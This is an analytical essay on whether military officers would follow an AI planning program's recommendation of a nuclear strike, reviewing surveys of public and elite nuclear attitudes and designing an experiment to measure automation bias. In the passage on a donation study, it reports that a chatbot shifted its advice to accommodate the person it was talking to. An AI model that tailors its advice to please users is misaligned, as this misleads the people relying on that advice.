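Burga gives further reasons to expect a smaller effect in a real crisis. If people rely on AI to save effort, they should make more effort when millions of lives are at stake. Leaders may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Three of the 34 people in the control group started a nuclear war over a crisis designed to look low-risk, without an AI recommending it, which offers some support for this concern about the sample. Some may have been confused by the time limit or treated the launch button as part of a game.

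His reasons to expect a larger effect are at least as persuasive. Stress, complexity and time pressure make it harder to think independently, and a real crisis would have more of all three. A real system might combine thousands of indicators, most of which its users could never inspect. Officers might also have years of good experience with the program, whereas his participants had four crises. If four successes were enough to produce the gap he found, years of them could make a failure hard to believe.

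A workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) treats AI outputs as less worrying when people can validate them without time pressure, and more worrying when they support a rapid decision and nobody can check them. Burga's participants had evidence they could check but almost no time. The colonel at the port has until evening, but the extra time does not help because nobody can check the forecast.

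The decisions also differ. Burga asked the participant whether an attack was coming, a question with a correct answer, and then gave the participant a president's power to launch. The colonel can only recommend an option. An officer who would refuse to launch a nuclear weapon might still recommend using one, assuming that the commander or the president would reject a bad recommendation.

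## What officers and officials say about nuclear use without AI advice

Three of the 34 people without AI in Burga's simulation launched nuclear weapons. The equivalent baseline for senior officers is the share who would endorse the nuclear strike on the port when no program recommends it. No published survey of officers appears to include such a scenario. Surveys on related questions suggest that officers are more reluctant than the public. They also show that changing one fact in a vignette can shift officials' answers by more than 20 percentage points.

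### Support rises with military benefit

Most experiments on nuclear use have surveyed ordinary citizens. The best known is Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013), which tested how strong the nuclear taboo is among Americans. If people find nuclear use unthinkable, almost none should support it, even when a nuclear weapon would work much better than a conventional one. Press and colleagues found only a weak aversion, and people's answers depended largely on the strike's military usefulness.

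A later experiment shows how much a military benefit can increase support for nuclear use. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Each person chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. The researchers randomly varied how many American troops would die if the war continued, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

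When the article gave no figure for American losses, 13.8 percent of respondents preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people. When the strike would save 40,000 troops, 50 percent preferred it. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose less, from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Even when either strike would save only 100 troops, more than a fifth of respondents chose it.

Slovic and colleagues attribute these answers to cognitive biases, but anyone who weighs costs against benefits would be expected to give more support to a strike that saves more troops. The weak response to civilian deaths is harder to defend. Averaged over the different troop losses, 31.6 percent supported the smaller strike and 27.6 percent supported the larger one, which killed 20 times as many people. The margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 3.6 points either way. Each respondent saw only one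 of the two death tolls, and Slovic and colleagues argue that people struggle to feel the difference between two very large numbers without seeing them side by side.

Support for the strike also depended on how its benefit was presented. More people supported it when it cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though it saved 8,000 lives in both versions.

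Given these results, it is misleading to speak of a single baseline for nuclear use. In the port vignette, support would depend on how many friendly troops are at risk and how likely the conventional options are to work. A planning program would supply both numbers, and if only the group with AI advice saw them, researchers could not separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of learning that the strike would save 8,000 lives.

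Whether the enemy has nuclear weapons also matters. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist who ran similar experiments in the United States and India, reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of the public supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the targets in those experiments had nuclear weapons, whereas the colonel's enemy does and could retaliate with them.

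### Why officers are more reluctant

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, report a substantial gap between British parliamentarians and citizens. Their finding contradicts an earlier suggestion by Press and colleagues that elites might not think very differently from the public about nuclear weapons.

The most relevant comparison comes from David Logan of Tufts University, who ran parallel experiments on the American public and on US military officers and strategists. He surveyed one public sample before the war in Ukraine began and another after. The officers and strategists, whom he describes as highly elite, were also surveyed after it began. Logan's *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds that the public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. The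 later public sample is the fairest comparison for the officers, since the war may have changed how everyone thought about nuclear weapons.

Logan attributes the gap to knowledge and salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone and how often it comes to mind. Most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them, so they may rely mostly on a vignette that describes a useful strike. Officers and strategists are more likely to draw on their own ideas about fallout, retaliation and the end of an 80-year tradition of non-use. Logan also found that members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or for whom the issue was highly salient, were less likely to support using them.

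The claim about public ignorance is plausible. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 30 percent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, and 43 percent with the weapons' effects. The survey did not test what they knew.

It is less certain that knowledge causes the restraint. People who read about nuclear weapons may do so because the weapons already horrify them, and they may differ from others in education or politics. Experiments that randomly assign the information provide better evidence. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells gave some people a vivid account of the aftermath of a nuclear blast, which lowered both preference for nuclear use and approval of it. In another, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery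 reminded people of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians, and support for bombing a city fell. Information can therefore make the public more restrained, but neither experiment shows that it explains officers' restraint.

Officers may also hold back because they would bear some responsibility for the result, or because their profession has taught them that the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president. If restraint comes from knowledge of nuclear weapons, a colonel who has spent 20 years planning conventional operations may have less of that knowledge than Logan's strategists, and a program's confident forecasts might fill the gap. If restraint comes from a sense of responsibility, the colonel's lack of nuclear training should matter less.

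Even if far fewer officers than members of the public would choose a nuclear strike, the two could react similarly to a new fact or a recommendation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of 162 experiments on both elites and the public, which found that both groups generally responded to the treatments in the same way.

Equally persuasive advice can produce different percentage-point effects in groups with different baselines. Suppose a recommendation doubles anyone's odds of choosing the nuclear option. In a public sample where 40 percent would choose it without advice, the odds rise from 2 to 3 up to 4 to 3, and support rises to 57 percent. Among officers who start at 10 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9, and support rises to 18 percent. The effect is 17 points in the public sample and 8 among officers, although the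 advice was equally persuasive in both groups. Comparisons of officers with civilians should therefore report baselines along with effects, so that officers don't appear more resistant to machine advice than they are.

### Veterans and the order to bomb a city

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 750 veterans and active-duty personnel between June 9 and 23, 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The lab asked whether they would obey an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse and 14 percent chose "other".

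The margin of error on each figure is 4.3 points, too large to tell whether compliance or refusal was more common. Many of those who chose "other" attached conditions, such as whether an enemy had already used nuclear weapons against the United States or whether they trusted the president's motives. Others would have asked for more information, protested up the chain of command or resigned.

Few of the 2025 respondents were likely to have been senior officers. *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* describes the sample from a similar survey that the Human Security Lab ran in July and August 2024. Of the military respondents in that survey, 47 percent were 65 or older and only 29 percent had a four-year degree or more. US officers normally need a bachelor's degree, so at least two-thirds of these respondents had probably served in the enlisted ranks. If the 2025 sample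 was similar, the 44 percent figure mostly describes what former enlisted personnel think they would have done.

The military sample was also more Republican than the lab's sample of the general population (48 percent against 38). In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, Republicans supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people about twice as often as Democrats (43.5 percent against 20.6), mainly because more of them held punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty. If a comparison between soldiers and civilians ignores party, part of the difference it finds will be due to politics.

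Willingness to obey an order is a poor guide to what a staff officer would recommend. An officer who refuses an order can lose their career or face a court-martial, but the colonel at the port can reject the nuclear option just by supporting another one. Some people who would carry out the strike out of duty would surely advise against it first. The question also concerned a city, whereas the colonel's target is a landing force.

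Another question in the 2025 survey is more relevant to the strike on the port. Only 32 percent of respondents wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear use, while 47 percent would allow it only in "limited and extreme circumstances" and 21 percent said never. The lab then asked those who favoured limits which ones they wanted, and 62 percent would permit nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. If that follow-up went to the 47 percent, then 29 percent of the whole sample gave this answer, and half the sample, including the 21 percent who said never, held views that would rule out the strike on the port, because the enemy there has not used nuclear weapons.

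Support for the president's sole authority fell by 10 points over the two weeks of the survey. UMass Amherst presents this drop as a response to the Iran crisis. The lab split the answers into three phases. If each phase had about 250 respondents, the margin of error for a difference between two phases would be about 10 points, as large as the drop. Different people also answered in each phase, and those who reply to a survey at once may not resemble those who reply a week later.

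Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, sees signs in the survey that the nuclear taboo is getting stronger. Support for every kind of limit on launch authority had risen since the summer of 2024. But the presidency had also passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and people may want to restrict a particular president even if their views on nuclear weapons haven't changed.

### How public opinion moves officials

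Smetana and colleagues asked people to give advice, which is much closer to the colonel's job. They surveyed 103 members of the British parliament and used the online platform Prolific to recruit 420 US and 406 UK government employees in policy roles. Each person imagined being the national security adviser to the president or the prime minister and read a classified memo about a crisis.

In the main scenario, Iran has attacked US or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The American or British leader had publicly threatened a nuclear response to any use of chemical weapons. The military now offers a divided government two options. One uses a few nuclear missiles against key military sites, with significant collateral damage and a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile. The other uses many conventional missiles, with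 some collateral damage and a moderate chance of success.

The researchers randomly varied an opinion poll in the memo. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent would oppose it. A third of the government employees read nothing about public opinion. The table gives the share of participants who answered "likely", with those told of public opposition before the arrow and those told of public support after it. The last column comes from another scenario, in which Pakistan has used tactical nuclear weapons against Indian troops and the poll is of the Indian public.

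| Sample | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expect their own leader to prefer one | Expect India's leader to prefer nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| UK government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

One line about a poll raised the share of US officials who would advise a nuclear strike by 23 points. The margin of error on that increase is around 11 points either way, with about 140 people in each group. The 16-point rise among parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, which is unsurprising with about 50 people in each group.

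Public opinion also affects military officers' views. Smetana and colleagues cite an experiment by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which US officers' support for an operation in Somalia was 15 points higher when the public backed it than when the public opposed it. That operation was conventional, but the effect was similar in size to those among British officials and parliamentarians in the nuclear scenario.

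The poll results offer a rough yardstick for the effect of a machine's advice. Reliable AI advice raised launches by 23 points in Burga's thesis, the same as the poll effect among US officials. But Burga compared advice with no advice, while the poll effect is the difference between strong public support and strong opposition. Officials who saw no poll generally fell between those two groups. If they were halfway, a favourable poll alone added about 11 points among US officials and 8 among British ones. A machine's recommendation that moved officers by 10 points would therefore have about as much influence as a poll showing that four-fifths of the country wanted the strike.

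The table is also relevant to whether officers would recommend a strike expecting someone above them to stop it. In all three samples, more people expected their leader to prefer the nuclear option than would advise it themselves. Among US officials facing public opposition, 48 percent thought the president would probably want the strike, and 34 percent would recommend it. Few of these officials could have been counting on the president to reject bad advice. An adviser who expects the leader to favour a strike may still go along with it or argue harder against it.

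Public opinion had a weaker effect once the enemy had used nuclear weapons. In another scenario, North Korea fires two nuclear missiles at a carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 40,000 people. More participants supported a nuclear response than in the Iran scenario, and the poll changed their advice by only 9 to 11 points. That effect was statistically significant only among UK government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that after a nuclear attack, strategic needs such as destroying the enemy's remaining weapons may outweigh domestic politics.

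Neither scenario matches the port, where the United States would use nuclear weapons first against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had already used its own. The closest evidence is from the public. Smetana and colleagues report that Lauren Sukin found low support among Americans and South Koreans for nuclear first use against Russia or North Korea. The 34 percent of US officials who would advise a strike on Iran against the public's wishes is therefore probably too high a baseline for the port, even before accounting for the extra reluctance Logan found among officers.

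The respondents also differed from real nuclear advisers. A government employee who takes paid surveys on Prolific may work on housing or transport, a job that would not have prepared them for a memo about nerve agents. Researchers use such respondents because they are much easier to recruit than serving officers.

### When the enemy's nuclear weapons are automated

Only one of these experiments on officials involves a machine, a Russian AI system. Schwartz and Horowitz questioned 117 British members of parliament in October 2024 about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. He makes an ordinary threat in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each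 member read both versions in random order.

Support for using missiles or aircraft was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated, but the members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their 39 percent estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason to avoid the risk. Or they may have thought they could justify backing down to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The study's design could also explain the result, because people who read two versions of a story that differ in one detail may conclude that the detail ought to matter. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts results, and showing everyone both versions yields more data from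 a small sample.

Members of the British public reacted differently. In a sample of 800, each of whom read only one version, people thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 points more likely when the threat was automated. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely, while the parliamentarians showed no significant difference on accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith in the testing a country would do before switching on such a system. But only 117 parliamentarians responded, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they saw no extra danger.

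Officers could easily be wary of an adversary's launch computer and still follow their own planning software. For instance, they might accept a program's warning that the enemy's retaliation is automatic and drop the nuclear option as a result. The experiment is more useful for showing what to measure. If Schwartz and Horowitz had asked the parliamentarians only for a probability, they would have concluded that automation made no difference. A study of officers should therefore record both what they believe about the enemy and which option they choose.

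### How the list of options changes the choice

A planning program can also influence a decision by determining which options the staff sees. Later in the survey by Slovic and colleagues, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan. All of them could now continue the ground war, drop a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians or drop one that would kill 2 million. Half had previously considered only the smaller strike, and half only the larger one.

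| Strike considered at first | Chose it at first | Chose either strike from the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Killing 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the less deadly strike to the list raised overall support for nuclear use by 12.4 points, while adding the deadlier one made almost no difference. About one in five of the people who had refused to kill 2 million civilians now agreed to kill 100,000, and one respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

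Part of that rise needs no psychological explanation, because a person can consistently reject 2 million deaths and accept 100,000. The two groups' final answers help separate this from the effect of comparison. By then everyone had the same list of options, and the groups differed only in which strike they had been randomly assigned to consider first. Support was 7.8 points higher among those who had started with the larger strike, with a margin of error of just under 4 points. If people had fixed views about the options, support should have been about the same in both groups. Considering something much worse first apparently made the smaller strike more acceptable. The other 4.6 points of the rise could simply be due to adding an option that more people could accept.

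Slovic and colleagues conclude somewhat more broadly that opponents of a limited strike are more likely to change their view when it appears beside a more extreme one. Results from the group first offered the smaller strike give this little support. When the larger strike was added, only 39 of the group's roughly 840 opponents of nuclear use switched to the smaller one, while 36 supporters switched to the ground war. The order in which people saw the options seems to have mattered more than the presence of an extreme one.

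Support for the smaller strike was also about 46 points higher among people who said it mattered to them that killing 100,000 people is better than killing 2 million. They gave this reason after choosing, so it may have been a justification rather than the cause of their choice.

These respondents were members of the public, and officers who write lists of options for a living may be quicker to notice when one option makes another look moderate. Officers could still encounter the same sequence when a system like COA-GPT revises its drafts. Suppose the program's first draft for the port includes a high-yield weapon that would destroy the surrounding city, the commander objects, and the next draft replaces it with a low-yield strike on the docks. The staff would see the low-yield strike as an improvement, even if the program never recommended it. To separate this effect from that of a recommendation,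 researchers would have to show the same options in the same order to officers with and without AI advice.

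## An experiment that would measure following a machine's nuclear option

Researchers could turn the decision at the port into an experiment by randomly dividing officers into five groups. All of them would read the same page, which would briefly describe the war, the landing force and the evening deadline. It would then list two conventional options and one using a single low-yield nuclear weapon, with forecasts of friendly losses, civilian deaths and chances of success. The page would name no real country, weapon or plan, because officers can choose without those details and real names would lead them to draw on what they know about actual plans.

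The five groups would differ only in the recommendation they read. One would read that an AI planning system recommends the nuclear option, and another that it recommends the first conventional option. Two more would read the same recommendations, word for word, from the human planning staff. The fifth would read no recommendation. Without the conventional recommendations, researchers could not tell whether officers were especially reluctant to take AI advice on nuclear weapons or discounted AI advice on every subject.

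Each officer then endorses one option to the commander, and that choice is the main outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so every group should see the same layout and be told that the officer's name will appear on the endorsement. As secondary outcomes, officers would also rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and list any further information they want. A colonel who wants a second opinion on the fallout forecast still has to choose by evening, but the request would show hesitation that the choice alone would not.

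Officers' ratings of the adviser would be a poor substitute for measuring which option they choose. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the donation with an AI chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

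The same study shows why the advice should be a fixed text. When Maier and colleagues asked the chatbot directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, apparently because it accommodated the person it was talking to. If officers could argue with the planning program, they might end up judging different recommendations. Only 64 percent of the people who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, so the questionnaire should also ask officers at the end who they think made the recommendation.

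A written scenario also avoids the need to deceive officers about where advice comes from. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) explains that to keep advice the same across human and AI advisers, researchers must either deceive people about its source or find humans whose advice matches the machine's. Officers reading a hypothetical scenario know that both the staff and the program are invented.

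### Advice effects and source effects

Three comparisons answer the main questions. In each, P is the share of officers who endorse a given option.

AI advice effect = P(AI recommends it) − P(nobody recommends anything)

Source effect = P(AI recommends it) − P(staff recommends it)

Difference in source effects = source effect for the nuclear option − source effect for the conventional option

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

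| Option | No recommendation | Staff recommends it | AI recommends it | AI advice effect | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 16% | +6 points | −4 points |
| First conventional | 40% | 60% | 58% | +18 points | −2 points |

The group without a recommendation provides both baselines. In that group, 10 percent of officers endorse the nuclear option, 40 percent the first conventional option and 50 percent the second. The difference in source effects is −4 − (−2), or −2 points, so officers in this example discount the machine's advice slightly more when it recommends a nuclear weapon. Officers who get that recommendation from the machine still endorse the nuclear strike more than one and a half times as often as officers with no advice.

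The two options have very different baseline rates of endorsement, so odds and percentage points give different results, as they did in the earlier comparison of officers with the public. The staff's recommendation multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.25 for both options, while the AI's multiplies them by about 1.7 for the nuclear option and 2.1 for the conventional one. Measured in odds, only the AI is less persuasive when the weapon is nuclear. Odds are the better measure for testing whether nuclear advice persuades less, but percentage points are more useful to a commander who wants to know how many officers would change their choice.

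A very low baseline would cause a different problem. If only 3 percent of officers endorsed the strike on the staff's advice, the source effect could not fall below −3 percentage points, however much they disliked advice from a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suspected a similar limit in one of the public surveys in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier account of their experiments on automated nuclear threats. Support for nuclear disarmament was already so low after an ordinary nuclear threat that automating the threat may have had little room to reduce it further. A pilot study could check whether the port scenario has this problem. If hardly anyone chose the nuclear option, the researchers could make the conventional options less likely to succeed, though the results would then apply to a more desperate situation.

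### How many officers the comparisons need

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of officers in each group who endorse the option. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent requires n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 59 officers per group.

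| What the study should detect | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| 10% against 30% | 59 |
| 20% against 30% | 291 |
| A 10-point difference between two source effects | 541 (four groups) |
| The example's AI advice effect on the nuclear option, 10% against 16% | 489 |
| The example's source effect on the nuclear option, 20% against 16% | 1,443 |
| The example's 2-point difference in source effects | 15,249 (four groups) |

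Detecting a difference between two source effects requires so many officers because the estimate combines the random error of four groups. If 20 percent of officers endorse the option in three groups and 30 percent do in the fourth, the bracketed sum in the formula is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.69. Dividing by 0.10² and multiplying by 7.84 gives 541 officers in each group, or 2,164 in all. Detecting the 2-point difference in the invented example would require about 61,000 in all.

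Lushenko's conjoint experiment had about 90 to 100 officers. A team that recruited 300 could still put only 60 in each of the five groups, enough to detect a rise from 10 to 30 percent but little else. It would do better to drop the conventional recommendations and put 100 officers in each of the three remaining groups, which would let it detect a rise from 10 to about 25 percent. The team could then no longer test whether officers treat nuclear advice differently from conventional advice, but 300 officers would realistically be too few to find that out anyway.

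Small studies of experts often run into this limit. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared the benefit of AI help for intermediate and senior physicians, 42 in all, and found no significant difference (p = 0.10). It warns against treating this as evidence of equal benefit. The same warning would apply to a study of 300 officers that found "no difference" between nuclear and conventional advice.

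Researchers also have reason to plan for a small source effect. In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. The Israeli strike experiments found that the source mattered, so a larger effect is possible when the decision is to kill. But a study that can detect only a 20-point source effect would depend on a result well outside what most of this research has found.

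### Showing each officer several scenarios

One way to need fewer officers is to have each of them make several decisions. With n officers in each of two separate groups, the variance of the difference between the groups' averages is 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. If the same n officers answer under both conditions, the variance is:

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between an officer's two answers. Hawkish officers are likely to favour the nuclear option whoever recommends it, and cautious officers are likely to oppose it, so comparing each officer's two answers removes much of this variation. If ρ is 0.5, a study needs about 145 officers answering twice to detect the difference between 20 and 30 percent, compared with 582 if they are split into two groups and answer once each. Even if the two answers were unrelated, the study would need only half as many officers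 as the two-group design, because each officer answers twice.

Asking each participant more than once can distort the results somewhat. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign that repeated questions changed the results of survey experiments, and many researchers adopted the method. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then replicated six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans. They found that asking people more than once typically cut the standard error by about half but also shrank the measured effects by about 20 percent on average. They still recommend the method for most purposes.

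The trade-off looks worthwhile for a study of officers. If a true 10-point effect shrank to 8 points, the number of officers needed would rise from 145 to about 227, still well under half of 582. The distortion matters more in very large studies, where the standard error is small and a 2-point bias could be the largest remaining error. Schwartz and Horowitz made the same choice for their small sample of members of parliament.

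Carryover is a more serious worry, because reading one scenario may change how an officer answers the next. Suppose the true source effect is −4 points, with 20 percent endorsing the strike on the staff's advice and 16 percent on the AI's. Half the officers get the AI's recommendation first, and it alarms some of them enough to make them warier of any nuclear recommendation. In the next scenario, only 14 percent of this group endorse the strike on the staff's advice, so the AI appears 2 points more persuasive than the staff. The other half get the staff's recommendation first, which doesn't alarm them, and they show the true effect of −4. The two halves average −1, so the study would miss most of the officers' reluctance to follow the AI.

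Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that, in general, the combined estimate equals the true effect plus δ/2, where δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Carryover therefore does no harm if it is the same in both orders. Researchers often test for a difference and combine all the answers if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the experiment's own test for an effect, so it can easily miss a harmful difference. When they subtracted 0.20 scale points from the second answers of everyone in a real survey who had seen the versions in one order, the test still did not detect a difference.

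They recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that carryover should be about equal, then reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. That argument would be hard to make in the port case, since a nuclear recommendation from a machine could easily disturb officers more than one from colleagues. But later scenarios cannot affect the answers to the first, so those answers form an ordinary experiment with separate groups. The researchers should report that result alongside the combined one, though it will be less precise.

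The later scenarios should also describe different situations, such as an airfield or a mountain pass, and rotate so that each one appears equally often with each recommendation. The orthopedic study's physicians judged the same 40 cases before and after receiving AI help on the same day, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case. Different situations would also make it less obvious that the study is about the source of the advice, although guessing the purpose may not matter much. In five experiments with more than 12,000 people, described in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what the researchers were looking for, and the effects stayed the same. Those participants had no careers at stake, though, and officers might care more about how their answers look.

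### What else the label "AI" suggests

An officer who reads that an AI system recommends an option may assume that the system produced it in seconds, that it compared thousands of variants, that it lacks experience of war, or that no lawyer reviewed the option. Any of these assumptions could change the officer's choice. If officers discount the AI's option only because they assume no lawyer has reviewed it, the source effect would disappear once the command added a legal review.

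Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain what an experiment needs to avoid this confusion. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about everything in the background:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Z is the version a person reads, and B is that person's beliefs about the background. Random assignment does not guarantee this equality, because it makes the groups of readers alike but does not control what they infer from the text.

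Dafoe and colleagues tested the problem on 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The first group was more likely to believe that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an ally of the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, those beliefs might be the reason rather than democracy itself.

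Whether such assumptions spoil the experiment depends on what the researchers want to know. A command about to install a planning program wants to know how its officers will react, assumptions included, and labeling the source simply "AI" is enough to measure that. To find out whether officers object to machine advice as such, researchers have to make the program and the staff alike in every other respect.

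Dafoe and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Asking people to treat the scenario as general rather than about a real country had little effect. Adding details about trade and alliances brought beliefs about those subjects closer together but rarely made them equal, and people still had different ideas about the country's religion and wealth. The most effective method was a story in which chance determined whether the country stayed a democracy. In one version, a gunman kills the president of a fragile democracy and the army takes over. In the other, the president survives and the country remains a democracy.

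In the port scenario, the researchers could tell every officer that the recommendation took four hours, that a military lawyer had reviewed it, and that the adviser had done equally well in last year's exercises. Officers might not believe all of this, since four hours is a strangely long time for a program to rank three options. The researchers could also say that the staff and the program both rank the options in every case, and that headquarters draws lots to decide whose ranking the officer sees. Officers would then have no reason to think that the program was in use because the staff was overwhelmed or the case was urgent.

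The draw would not change officers' beliefs about the program itself, such as how accurate it is, because those beliefs depend on the adviser's identity, whoever wins. The scenario should also state that the odds are equal. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, employees in a story either won or lost a lottery for free childcare, and people still formed different impressions of the employer depending on the result, perhaps because they took a win as a sign that the company offered many places.

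Researchers can check whether the changes worked with placebo tests, which look for differences where there should be none. They could ask officers how long the recommendation took, whether a lawyer had approved it and how often the adviser had been right before. If the AI and staff groups give different answers, officers have inferred more from the label than who made the recommendation. Officers who have just rejected the AI's advice might rate its past accuracy lower to justify themselves, so it would be better to ask a separate group that reads the scenario but makes no decision.

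Human and machine advisers also write differently in practice, and giving both the same wording removes that difference. In the donation study, the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, studied style and label separately by showing 285 American adults financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a professional planner or an online community. The recommendation stayed the same, but the label could be correct, missing or wrong. Style influenced more of people's judgments than the label did, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. If officers respond similarly, an experiment with identical wording could find almost no source effect even though a real staff memo and AI report would persuade them to different degrees. Participants said whether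 they would feel comfortable following the advice but did not make a decision, so the result is only a reason to test style in a later study.

### Planted flaws in place of an answer key

None of these comparisons shows whether officers who follow the AI are making a mistake. In medicine, researchers can compare each decision with a correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. All of them could examine the images themselves, but this did not ensure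 that they checked the suggestions well.

Researchers can plant an error that officers can recognize even though nobody has a correct answer for the port. In the guidance, the commander might require the harbor to be usable again within a month because relief supplies will come through it. A table attached to the recommended option would show the strike closing the harbor for a year. Any officer who compares the two can see the conflict, regardless of their views on nuclear weapons. The conventional recommendation can contain the same flaw if its missiles would sink ships across the harbor entrance. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would see a table without the error, in which the harbor reopens after three weeks.

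The flaw should appear in the last scenario, after the officers have seen several sound recommendations. It then can't affect the main comparisons, which use the first scenario, and the officers have a chance to develop some trust in the program, as in the mammogram study. Experienced planners should agree beforehand that the flaw is real and that the option contains no other obvious errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of automation bias among radiologists in training, similarly used invented cases that reviewers had agreed on.

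After officers choose, the questionnaire should ask all of them which problems the commander ought to know about, because counting endorsements of the flawed option is not enough. In the invented example, 84 of 100 officers reject the AI's nuclear recommendation even when it has no flaw, so a rejection is little evidence that an officer read the table. Suppose 60 of 100 officers report the harbor problem when the recommendation comes from the staff, and 45 of 100 when it comes from the AI. In the sound version, 10 of 100 in each group report a harbor problem that does not exist. Officers would then be overlooking more errors when the advice came from the AI. A general difference in how readily they report problems could not explain this, because both groups raised the same number of false alarms. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 170 officers per group.

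Medical studies offer little guidance on how large the gap might be. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing tissue samples abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The rate is far lower than for the mammograms, perhaps partly because these experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's.

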